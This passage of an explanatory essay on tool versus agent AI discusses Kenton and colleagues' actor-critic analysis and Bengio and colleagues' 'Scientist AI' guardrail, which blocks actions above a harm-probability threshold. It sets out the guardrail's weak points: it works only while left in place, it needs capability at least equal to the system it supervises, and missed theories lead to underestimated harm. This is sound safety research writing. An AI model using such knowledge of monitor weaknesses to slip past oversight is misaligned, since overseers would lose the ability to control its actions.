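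Kenton and colleagues analyse a standard reinforcement learning design with a similar structure. One part, the critic, is trained only to predict the reward of each action accurately, and the other, the actor, chooses actions based on those predictions. Someone who treated only the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that the system as a whole is not trying to influence the world.

Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an answer or action causes harm and block anything above a set threshold. With a threshold of 5%, it would block use of the chemical in the example, whereas the system that reported 1% would allow it. The same check could supervise ordinary AI agents. The guardrail works only while the operator leaves it in place, and it must be at least as capable as the system it supervises.

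It is also unclear whether anyone can build such a system. Calculating the exact probabilities is usually infeasible, so a neural network would have to approximate them. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping the world's mountains blind, with only an altimeter, which can miss a whole mountain range. If the search misses a theory that predicts harm, the guardrail's estimate of harm will be too low. They suggest starting with all the theories that human scientists have proposed and using stricter thresholds where the estimates are uncertain. Their claim that more computation makes the system safer is strongest when computation is unlimited, and their paper is a research plan rather than a report on a working system.

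The short-term proposal is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanations and serve as a guardrail. This is much more practical than the full design, but such a model has already learned to imitate people and may keep some of the tendencies that the full design is meant to avoid. Also, a forecast for an imagined world where nobody reacts to the prediction may be wrong once people read it.

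Tools would also have to compete with agents, which have the advantage Gwern described of choosing what to learn from. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system could train on examples generated by its own world model, so its progress would depend more on computation than on new data. They also argue that probabilistic predictions are enough to design good experiments, though someone would still have to carry them out.

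A participant in an online discussion of tools and agents took a position between these two, arguing that most of a system's intelligence comes from training a very large model to predict fixed data, and that agents are specialised additions to it. The results for language agents partly support this, since most of the Orchard model's bug-fixing score came from the stages before its own reinforcement learning. Its developers still added that stage, as most developers of such agents do.

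Bengio and colleagues expect that companies may build powerful agents despite the risks, and they designed the guardrail partly for that case. They also write that technical measures will not be enough without legislation, regulation and international treaties.
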